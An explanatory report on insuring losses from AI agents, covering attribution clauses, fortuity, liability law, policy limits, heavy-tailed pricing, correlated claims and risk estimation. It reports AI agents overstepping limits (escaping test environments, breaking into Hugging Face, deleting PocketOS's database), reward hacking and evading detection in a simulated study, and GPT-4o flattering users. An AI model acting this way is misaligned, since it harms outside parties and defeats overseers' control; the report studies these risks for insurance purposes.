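Cyber insurers already know that making cover depend on who acted can be expensive. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world from a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

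A New Jersey appeals court nevertheless ruled for Merck in 2023. It held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not apply to an attack on a supplier of commercial accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. The food company Mondelez, which had claimed more than $100 million from Zurich over the same malware, had settled in 2022.

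Lloyd's responded by requiring its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies, from March 2023, to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function, and to explain how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Under model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located attributed the attack to a state. If that government took too long or reached no view, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence. The association later published alternative clauses without an attribution procedure, which left the parties to argue attribution under the general law.

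This arrangement makes an insurance claim depend partly on a government, which may stay silent for diplomatic reasons. AI also makes it harder to apply the 2021 clauses, which refer to the use of a computer system "by or on behalf of a state". If a military hacking agent exceeded its orders and attacked hospitals in a neutral country, the state would have started the agent but not directed the attack, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the clauses applied. The hospitals' logs might look the same whether a state, a criminal or nobody was in control.

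A policy for loss of control would do better to define the event by what a system did to the policyholder's machines or to outsiders, regardless of who was behind it. The insurer would then also cover some ordinary hacking and would have to charge for that. But a policyholder with both cyber and AI cover would be less likely to wait years for payment while the two insurers disputed who was behind the loss and therefore which of them should pay.

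### When a deliberate act is still an accident

Insurance covers a loss only if it is accidental, a requirement lawyers call fortuity. The standard American general liability form therefore excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

The final words matter most for AI. Household insurers pay when a dog deliberately bites a visitor, because the owner did not intend the bite. Courts have reasoned similarly about people. In 2018 the California Supreme Court considered a construction firm, Ledesma & Meyer, whose employee had sexually abused a 13-year-old pupil while working at a school. The abuse was intentional, but the court held that the firm's own alleged negligence in hiring and supervising the man could still count as an accident, since the firm had not intended the harm.

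On that reasoning, a misaligned AI that deliberately attacks a stranger causes an accident from its owner's standpoint. Because the AI is not an insured, the insurer can apply the exclusion without deciding whether the AI had intentions. A policy that made those intentions relevant, for example by excluding "intentional acts by any AI system", would remove most of the cover a buyer wanted.

The developer's intentions can still put coverage at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both told their models to hack. In California, a deliberate act is generally not an accident, even if the resulting harm was a surprise, unless a further, unexpected event produced the harm. The agents' discovery of a way onto the internet looks like such an event. It would not be one if an engineer had opened the connection knowing what would probably follow, and the engineer's knowledge counted as the company's.

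Frontier developers publish documents about how their models could deceive, escape or break into systems. If a model later causes harm in one of these ways, an insurer might quote the developer's own documents to argue that the developer "expected" it.

Courts have usually required more than awareness of a risk before denying cover. Montrose, a former maker of DDT, bought liability policies after the US Environmental Protection Agency had warned the company that it might have to help pay for cleaning up a toxic waste site. In 1995 the California Supreme Court held that the warning did not rule out cover, because Montrose's liability was still uncertain when the policies began.

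A policyholder has a weaker claim when a loss repeats. A faulty pump repeatedly sent sewage into a house in Carter Lake, Iowa, in the 1970s. A federal appeals court decided in 1979 that the city's insurance covered the first flood but not the later ones, because by then the city knew the cause and hadn't fixed it. A developer that discovered a break-in, changed nothing and ran the same model in the same environment would be in much the same position as the city.

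This distinction is harder to draw when a model runs many times. If a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 runs and a company runs it a million times a month, it can expect about ten violations a month. No one can predict which runs will break the rule, but some almost certainly will. Supermarkets can likewise expect some customers to slip on wet floors, and their insurers still treat each fall as an accident. The insurers also tend to set a large deductible, so the supermarket pays for routine falls itself.

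An AI insurance policy could settle most of this in advance. It could state that a published risk assessment is not by itself evidence that the developer expected a loss. Otherwise the developer's lawyers would have good reason to cut the frank parts from its safety reports. The policy could still exclude repeat losses from a fault that the developer had confirmed and left in place for 30 days. Disclosure also helps the developer because an insurer that received the risk assessment before selling the policy would find it hard to claim later that the developer hid the danger.

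### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Outsiders such as Hugging Face have three main routes to compensation under American law:

| Rule | What the victim has to prove | Difficulty for Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a defective product that caused the harm | OpenAI was testing the model, not supplying it |
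| Strict liability | The defendant's activity caused the harm | A court would have to treat the test as abnormally dangerous, like blasting |

Under negligence, an insurer has to guess what a judge will consider reasonable. A test environment that looked adequate in June 2026 looked careless by August. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, although design claims usually still depend on whether a safer alternative existed. Courts have begun to apply it to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product claim proceed against a chatbot's developer, and warns that dividing liability between developers, data providers, deployers and users will be difficult. Strict liability removes the question of care, so more claims succeed but there is less to argue about in each.

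The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If a company fails to produce relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. A company that failed to keep logs would therefore be in a weaker position. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but a developer that had described the defect in its own safety report would struggle to use this defence.

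Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only individuals can claim, damage to data used for professional purposes is not covered, and OpenAI had not put the model on the market. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament now see the 2026 incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

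The US Congress has enacted none of the several proposals before it. The draft SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In November, they promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their December discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

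The word "unintended" would suit insurers, because harm that the developer did not intend also meets the fortuity test. But the bill would need to specify whose intention counts. If a criminal uses a prompt injection to make an agent steal money, the criminal intended the theft, while the developer and deployer did not. The developer would be liable for that theft if "unintended" means unintended by the developer. If it means unintended by anyone, the victim would have to show that no human wanted the theft, and may need a web page that has since disappeared to do so. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so policies sold next year will probably have to work under existing law.

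Other federal proposals divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would treat deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system as developers. It would also hold the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, so a victim could collect the full damages from either company, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. This helps victims, but an insurer covering a deployer with 5% of the blame may have to pay the whole claim if the developer has no money.

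Some people would reduce liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that offer companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Trout and colleagues oppose such blanket immunity, which would also shrink the market for liability insurance.

### Making the developer the only party to sue

Trout's scheme of capped, no-fault liability for a Critical AI Occurrence would avoid much of the argument about blame, because victims could sue only the frontier developer, not the vendor or the deployer. The developer would keep only a couple of defences, such as showing that the victim had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.

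The argument for holding the developer liable is that it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Trout cites economic studies that find deployers can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous, or as developers come to know much more than their customers. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) also argued for strict liability for the creators of frontier models. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written a few months later, recommended strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

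Exclusive liability would also free up insurance capacity. Suppose one insurer sells a developer, a vendor and a deployer $100 million of liability cover each, and all three depend on the same model. One disaster could cost the insurer $300 million, so it has to hold capital against all three policies. If only the developer can be held liable, the insurer can offer that developer up to $300 million of cover with the same capital.

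Under an exclusive rule, a victim in the compressor case could claim without the table of reruns, though the loss would be too small to qualify as a Critical AI Occurrence. The victim would still have to show which developer's model had acted, so the rule would help little if the model was a disguised copy or if agents from three developers had reacted to one another.

Companies may also sue each other later over who was to blame. Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability usually governs only whom victims can sue, and leaves the developer free to recover money from others. A powerful developer could put a duty to reimburse it in its standard contract. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. It also exempts deployers, but leaves existing negligence law in place, so an insurer would still have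 to allow for negligence claims against them.

A second lawsuit might be worthwhile, because exclusive liability gives deployers less reason to be careful. A hospital could connect an agent to its drug pumps with no manual override and owe the patients nothing. Trout's answer, that deployers matter less as autonomy increases, is not convincing for decisions about permissions. PocketOS lost its database partly because the agent could access a token for the whole account, which the model's developer could not have known. Letting developers recover money from reckless deployers would restore some of the deployers' incentive to be careful, and victims would not have to wait for the companies to resolve their dispute.

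A related objection is that developers would pay for harm they could not control. The Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* makes this complaint about New York's RAISE Act, comparing it to holding Ford responsible whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. The comparison has some force when a person uses a model to commit a crime, but much less when the model acts against everyone's instructions, which is closer to a car driving off by itself.

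Another worry is that the cap will encourage developers to take bigger risks, because it limits what they can lose. Trout replies that developers are already partly judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay all the damages a court might order. A cap well above a developer's own resources, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does. Trout accepts that the cost could keep new developers out of the market, but expects a few companies to dominate it anyway. The studies Trout cites are inconclusive on whether strict liability would slow useful innovation.

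The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, contains a milder version of the idea. Deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Victims could still sue the deployer if the developer went bankrupt. But the deployer's insurer would then depend on the developer staying solvent, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer and bring claims against all its customers at once.

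Under Trout's proposal, companies would also fight over whether a loss counted as a Critical AI Occurrence. Below the threshold, ordinary law applies and victims can sue anyone, while above it only the developer pays. After a large loss, every deployer and its insurer would want the event to count as critical, and the developer would want the opposite. If the threshold were $1 billion and early estimates of the damage ran from $800 million to $1.3 billion, nobody would know whether victims could sue anyone besides the developer until the damage had been tallied.

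## Capping the loss: limits, correlated claims and available capital

A policy's limit fixes in advance the most the insurer can owe, but it does not reduce the damage. In the workshop fire, the limit left the furniture maker owing $300,000 for the merchant's ruined stock. If the furniture maker had been unable to pay, the merchant would have lost that money.

The loss from the fire also had a natural limit, because a building can burn down only once, but the harm from a runaway AI agent has no such limit. An insurer can limit the harm indirectly by requiring controls, such as a cap on an agent's daily spending. But a loss of control begins when the agent exceeds its permissions, and these controls work only while it stays within them.

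An insurer can end up paying more than the policy's limit. A policy that caps each event at $50 million but sets no annual maximum could pay $250 million for five events. American general liability policies usually pay the policyholder's legal costs on top of the limit, while errors and omissions (E&O) and cyber policies usually deduct them from it. Courts can also override a limit when an insurer behaves badly. Rosina Crisci, a Californian landlord, had $10,000 of cover when a tenant fell through a staircase. Her insurer refused to settle for about that amount, and a jury then awarded $101,000. In 1967 the California Supreme Court made the insurer pay the whole award.

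### Pricing a slice of an unlimited loss

Insurers often model very large losses with a Pareto curve, which gives the chance that a loss exceeds any amount *x* once an event has happened:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest loss on the curve, and α is the tail exponent, which determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. Doubling the loss amount cuts the chance of exceeding it by 75% when α is 2, by 50% when α is 1, and by only 29% when α is 0.5.

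If the exponent is above 1, the average loss is α*m* / (α − 1). At 1 or below, the average is infinite, because the huge losses do not become rare fast enough to offset their size. An insurer that promised to pay the whole loss could not calculate a premium.

Suppose instead that the smallest loss is $100 million and the insurer covers only the layer from $1 billion to $2 billion. It pays nothing on a loss of $900 million, $300 million on a loss of $1.3 billion and $1 billion on anything above $2 billion. The insurer pays each successive dollar of the layer only if the loss is big enough to reach it. The expected payout is therefore the chance of exceeding *x*, added up over every *x* in the layer. In billions of dollars, that is the integral of (0.1 / *x*)^α from 1 to 2:

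- For α = 2, it is 0.01 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.005, or $5 million.
- For α = 1, it is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069, or $69 million.
- For α = 0.5, it is √0.1 × 2(√2 − 1) = 0.262, or $262 million.

| Tail exponent | Chance that an event reaches the layer | Average loss without a limit | Insurer's expected payout per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | $200 million | $5 million |
| 1 | 10% | Infinite | $69 million |
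| 0.5 | 32% | Infinite | $262 million |

The limit makes the insurer's average payout finite even when the average loss is infinite. The insurer cannot pay more than $1 billion per event, whatever the exponent, so it can price the layer. Its expected annual payout is the expected payout per event multiplied by the number of events it expects in a year.

Real losses are finite because there is a limit to what can be destroyed. But if losses on the heaviest-tailed of these curves stopped at $100 trillion, the average would still be about $200 billion per event. The insurer would expect to pay $262 million of that, and everyone else would bear the remaining 99.9%.

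The price of the layer also depends on the exponent, which nobody knows. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 multiplies the expected payout by 52, and a handful of real disasters would not be enough to show which value is right. If an insurer estimated an exponent of 1 from ten losses on this curve, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.48 to 1.71, which would put the expected payout anywhere between $11 million and $276 million.

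The disagreement widens for higher layers. For the layer from $10 billion to $20 billion, the expected payout is $500,000 with an exponent of 2 and $828 million with an exponent of 0.5. Given the same evidence, one competent underwriter could offer this cover at a very low price while another refused to sell it.

Pooling made the 10,000 workshops safe to insure, but heavy tails can spoil it. Suppose four insurers each face one independent loss from the curve, with no limit, and agree to split all four bills equally. A single loss must now reach $40 billion to cost each insurer $10 billion, but any of the four losses could be that large. With an exponent of 2, a loss four times as large is one-sixteenth as likely, so pooling cuts each insurer's chance of a $10 billion bill by about three-quarters. With an exponent of 0.5, a loss four times as large is half as likely, so pooling roughly doubles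 the chance. Trout and colleagues warn that pooling can break down in this way, with each new policy adding exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

A limit on each payout solves the problem only if the losses are independent, and losses from AI may not be. If they are, an insurer can pool four payouts of at most $1 billion each quite safely.

### When one model fails in thousands of companies

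Suppose an insurer has 5,000 policyholders, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $500 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $700 million. If instead all 5,000 companies use the same model, and they all claim when it fails and at no other time, the expected loss is still $500 million a year. But on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other, even though no claim exceeds its policy's limit.

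Real customers are less alike, but most rely on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Trout and colleagues report that three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and, again, Google) provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use.

Deliberate decisions, as well as bugs, can be a shared cause of losses. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. When a developer retires a popular model, thousands of products may change their behaviour at once. A court ruling can also expand liability under every policy in force. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

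They also give reasons to expect smaller totals. Each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another developer. If the failed model serves 40% of the 5,000 policyholders and half of those switch in time, the insurer owes $10 billion instead of $50 billion.

That is a fair estimate for an outage, which everyone notices, but backups are much less useful against loss of control. A misbehaving agent may appear to be working well, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, in which case nobody has a reason to switch. Spreading customers across developers doesn't guarantee independent losses either, because developers can share a supplier, as three did with Irregular.

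Harm could also spread between agents that share no model or supplier, if each reacts to what the others do. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. Existing safeguards, such as limits on how often a customer may call a model, mostly protect individual companies from overload. The researchers suggest that insurers fund circuit breakers for the whole agent economy, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. Circuit breakers would be one of the few ways for insurers to cap the harm itself, although they could not stop a model running on stolen computers outside the system.

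Trout and colleagues say that researchers have so far demonstrated attacks that would hit all agents at once only on a small scale, and that no major loss has followed. Insurers control the exposure by excluding large failures of upstream models and by keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Those exclusions are hard to apply without good logs, so low limits are more dependable.

An insurer could also set one limit for all its customers together, such as $1 billion for any single model's failure, and divide that sum in proportion to their losses. If claims totalled $50 billion, a company claiming its full $10 million of cover would receive $200,000. This protects the insurer from losses above the limit, but a customer cannot know what its own policy is worth without knowing how many others the insurer has signed up. Chubb has offered a less strict version since 2021, in cyber insurance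 policies with separate limits for "widespread events".

When policy limits are low, insurers' customers bear most of a large loss themselves. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services, estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. Insurers came through easily because their share was so small.

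### One occurrence or two

Most limits apply to each "occurrence" or "event", so the total payable depends on how many there were. The most expensive dispute over this followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seven weeks earlier, the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center and arranged about $3.55 billion of property insurance per occurrence from some two dozen insurers. Together they owed at most that amount if the two plane strikes counted as one occurrence, or about $7.1 billion if they counted as two.

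Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to decide which wording each insurer had agreed to. One form defined an occurrence to include all losses from "one series of similar causes". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attacks were a single occurrence under this definition. Another form left the word undefined, and in December 2004 a jury found two occurrences for the nine insurers bound by it. After a final settlement in 2007, the insurers' payments totaled about $4.55 billion, a figure that neither side had argued for.

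Arbitrators in London later counted two events under aviation reinsurance contracts, and the High Court upheld their decision in 2013. English tribunals usually ask whether losses share a time, a place, a cause and a human purpose. Those questions are easier to answer for hijackings than for software failures. If one faulty model version damages 1,000 companies over three weeks, the losses share a cause but not a time or place, and there may have been no human intent behind them.

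Policyholders do not always want a higher count. Suppose that a company has a limit of $10 million and a deductible of $1 million, both per event, and its agent makes the same mistake at six sites:

| Loss at each site | Insurer pays if it is one event | Insurer pays if it is six events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| $800,000 | $3.8 million | Nothing |

The company wants the losses counted as six events if they are large, so that the limit applies six times, but as one event if they are small, so that it pays only one deductible. Neither side knows in advance which argument it will need, so the best time to agree on a rule is when they sign the policy.

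The insurer then has to get its reinsurer to accept the same rule. Suppose the reinsurance covers losses between $100 million and $1.5 billion from any single event, and a faulty model produces 1,000 claims of $1 million each. The reinsurer pays $900 million if the contract treats the claims as one event, but nothing if it treats them as 1,000 events, because each claim is below $100 million. The insurer would then bear the full $1 billion. Property reinsurers often settle this with an "hours clause", which treats all the damage from a storm within a set period, such as 72 hours, as one event. A clause that short would split a three-week model failure into several events, and the insurer would bear the first $100 million of each.

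### How much money insurers have

According to the broker Aon, the world's reinsurers had $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, which pays claims when premiums are not enough. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and "virtually none" for larger ones, although $50 billion is only about 7% of reinsurers' capital. The industry has absorbed a larger loss from a single event, Hurricane Katrina, which cost insurers about $65 billion in 2005, or over $100 billion at today's prices.

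Reinsurers have already committed their capital to other risks. The same money backs cover for Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and much else, which works because those disasters rarely happen together. Reinsurers also have decades of storm records to help them decide how much Florida risk to accept. In cyber insurance, the established market closest to AI, insurers collect only about $16 billion in premiums a year worldwide and pass roughly half of that to reinsurers. A single $50 billion loss would use up about three years of cyber premiums.

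An AI catastrophe could also shrink insurers' capital. Trout and colleagues cite figures attributing about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT to companies linked to AI. If a disaster caused investors to sell those shares, insurers would lose money on their investments just as the claims arrived. By contrast, an earthquake in Japan does not usually reduce the value of an American insurer's investments.

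Trout and colleagues set the $50 billion threshold by judgement rather than deriving it from a model. Trout works for an AI insurer, which would benefit if someone else covered the losses above the threshold. Trout and colleagues also place all loss-of-control events above it, which confuses the type of event with its cost. An agent that hides on rented servers for a month might do $100 million of damage, which private insurers could easily cover. Such an event belongs above the threshold only if its possible losses have no believable upper bound, and even then a policy limit can cap what the insurer pays.

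Insurers may also pay for one catastrophe and then refuse to cover the next. They paid the claims from the 11 September attacks, but within days aviation insurers gave notice that they would cut airlines' cover for third-party war and terrorism damage to $50 million. Governments had to step in to keep planes flying. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would retreat in a similar way after an AI disaster, and that companies would abandon AI because they could no longer insure it.

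In the share prospectus (Form S-1) it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, the frontier AI developer Anthropic said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The dangers it described include AI systems that replicate or operate autonomously. Anthropic also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

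These statements are weaker evidence than they sound. Companies list even remote risks in their prospectuses, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for staying silent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such documents mostly boilerplate, though he thinks this one plays down the danger.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was 3% of Trout and colleagues' threshold, and insurers have understood copyright risk for generations. The shortfall may be due more to policy exclusions than to a lack of capital, but either way it left the company with a large bill. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties with no upper limit, so its liabilities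 could exceed any insurance it can buy.

### When the developer cannot pay the rest

Above the limit, victims have to collect from the developer, and a judgment-proof developer cannot pay. The table shows what happens if a developer has $2 billion of liability cover and owes nothing to anyone except the victims:

| Developer's assets | Harm to outsiders | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
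| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $130 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion | $28 billion | Nothing |
| $130 billion | $300 billion | $2 billion | $130 billion | $168 billion |
| $5 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | $23 billion |
| $200 million | $30 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $27.8 billion |

The smallest developer would probably not have bought that much cover. A company with $200 million to lose gains little from insurance above $200 million, because the extra money would protect only its victims. This is a common argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

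The top two rows are for a company roughly the size of Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A company that rich could pay damages for any AI loss that has occurred so far. But Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing, and it could not honour those contracts if a disaster stopped its sales. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually share what is left with the other unsecured creditors.

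Suppose that victims are owed $200 billion and computing suppliers claim $300 billion for broken contracts. The $131 billion then pays about 26 cents on the dollar, and victims receive $52 billion. The suppliers' claims might be much smaller, since they could rent the computers to someone else, though perhaps not at a good price just after an AI disaster. American liability policies normally still pay when the policyholder is bankrupt, so even a policy with a low limit gives victims some money that they don't have to share with the suppliers.

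A shortage of assets also weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer that can lose only $131 billion has an expected cost of $13.1 million, and an insurer with a $2 billion limit has an expected cost of $200,000. A safety measure that removed the danger for $20 million a year would be worth it for the public, but it would cost either company more than it saved them. The people who run these companies have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their reputations and their lives. Still, the example weakens the hope that insurers will police the worst risks, because an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its limit.

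Higher compulsory limits would narrow the gap, as far as available capital allows. Trout and colleagues also discuss making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot, which would give developers a reason to watch one another.

Weil, the law professor who wrote about catastrophe bonds with Reti, would make developers pay earlier by letting courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident to reflect how much worse it might have been. If an incident did $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion while it could still afford it. The court would have to estimate that probability, and a tenfold error would change the award to $100 million or $10 billion. Trout and colleagues note that restricting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, so the proposal conflicts with the aim of expanding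 cover. California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them themselves.

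## Estimating the chance and size of a loss without past losses

An insurer that sells loss-of-control cover has to estimate how often it will pay. Fire insurers start by counting past fires. Nobody has yet reported an AI system that escaped and kept running despite attempts to stop it, so an insurer covering that event has no past cases to count.

### What zero events can show

A clean record still carries some information. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for three years without such an event, which makes 15 developer-years. If the chance of an event in each developer-year were *p*, and the years were independent, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − *p*)^15. Statisticians usually report the highest value of *p* that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

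(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

The record is therefore consistent with any annual chance of a loss from zero to about 18%. With a $1 billion limit, the expected loss per developer could be between zero and $180 million a year. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 event-free developer-years, which these five companies would need 600 years to accumulate.

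Even 18% is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the chance of a loss stays the same from year to year. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold over the three years in the example. If only the latest year resembles the coming policy year, the insurer has five developer-years of relevant data, and the upper bound rises to 45%. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's risk was low mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, which is the condition most likely to change.

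Another approach is to use Bayesian methods, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as treating an expert's probability as a degree of belief and updating it as evidence arrives. Suppose one underwriter starts with an estimate of 1 in 10 and gives it the same weight as ten years of records containing one event. After 15 developer-years without an event, the estimate falls to 1 in 25. Another underwriter starts at 1 in 1,000, with the weight of 1,000 years of records containing one event, and moves only to 1 in 1,015. The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 40, and each depends mostly on where the underwriter started.

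Insurers therefore need other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | What it could support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses and event trees | A count of control incidents, and a chance for each later step | A yearly chance of a large loss, uncertain by a factor of thousands | Discounts for safeguards, and cover with a low limit |
| Test scores | Failures in simulated work, and how much the customer uses AI | An expected number of ordinary failures | A contract for frequent, modest losses |
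| Expert forecasts | The judgement of specialists and skilled forecasters | The chance of a broadly defined disaster | A discussion of how much capital or government help to plan for |
| Scenario costing | An imaginary disaster, and insurers' records of their own policies | The cost of that disaster, without its chance | A ceiling on an insurer's total exposure |

### Near misses and event trees

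Engineers often divide rare accidents into steps that happen more frequently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two standard methods. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the final accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

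Here is a very small event tree for a single developer, with invented numbers. The developer has four control incidents a year. There is a 1 in 100 chance that an incident spreads beyond its ability to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that an incident which spreads then costs $1 billion:

4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 a year

With a $1 billion limit, a chance of 4 in 10,000 a year gives an expected loss of $400,000 a year. The developer's logs might support the figure of four incidents, but the two chances it is multiplied by are guesses. If both are ten times too high, the chance of a loss is 4 in a million and the expected loss is $4,000. If both are ten times too low, the chance is 4 in 100 and the expected loss is $40 million.

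More near misses would narrow the range, but slowly. To show that the chance of spreading is below 1 in 100, the developer would need about 300 incidents, none of which spread, and that would take 75 years at four incidents a year. Nobody can test the other chance until some incidents spread.

Pooling incidents from several companies would speed this up. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found 22 incidents documented by a primary source between January 2025 and September 2026. Even if all 22 were independent cases that could have spread but didn't, the chance of an incident spreading could still be as high as 13%. The true uncertainty is larger, because companies choose which incidents to publish, and some of the 22 came from experiments that kept the agent's actions inside a test environment.

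Nuclear engineers also began with poor estimates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay from the research organisation SaferAI, describes how the American nuclear regulator published its first full probabilistic study of reactors in 1975, after one adviser had asked whether to attempt it before knowing how. The study found that small mishaps contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators worried about. The regulator withdrew its support for part of the study in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such small mishaps.

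The comparison with reactors is encouraging about the method, but reactor engineers had two advantages. They had records of how often individual valves and pumps failed, and those parts did not try to get around the backup systems. An AI agent blocked by one safeguard may try the next, and may learn something from the first attempt. If so, an event tree that multiplies the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent will underestimate the danger.

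SaferAI has applied the approach to people using AI for cyberattacks. Its researchers built nine models, split each attack into stages, and asked nine cybersecurity experts how much an AI of a given ability would improve the attacker's chances at each stage. One commenter doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates works better than asking the experts for the total damage, since attackers will try more often if attacks are profitable and defenders will spend more if they lose too much. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that the structure makes disagreements visible, but they accepted that their models treat all the inputs as independent. They said they are taking a "more qualitative" approach to loss of control, so even strong supporters of putting numbers on AI risk do not yet offer a number for it.

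Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, did attempt a full chain for an event like the Hugging Face break-in. In their simulation, an outside company suffers an incident only if five things happen in the same run: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets out of its test environment, obtains usable access, keeps it for long enough, and avoids detection. They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls:

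| Controls | Simulated incidents per 100 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Weak everywhere | 2.5 |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9 |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1 |
| Strong isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation | 0.3 |

Ozer and colleagues state that every input is an assumption and that the percentages are not predictions of real frequencies. They put more weight on the ranking, which stayed the same when they varied all the model's coefficients by up to 25% in 300 further trials. This result gives the ranking limited support, because they built the model so that stronger controls lower the chance of each step. A 25% variation is also small compared with the tenfold errors in the event tree above.

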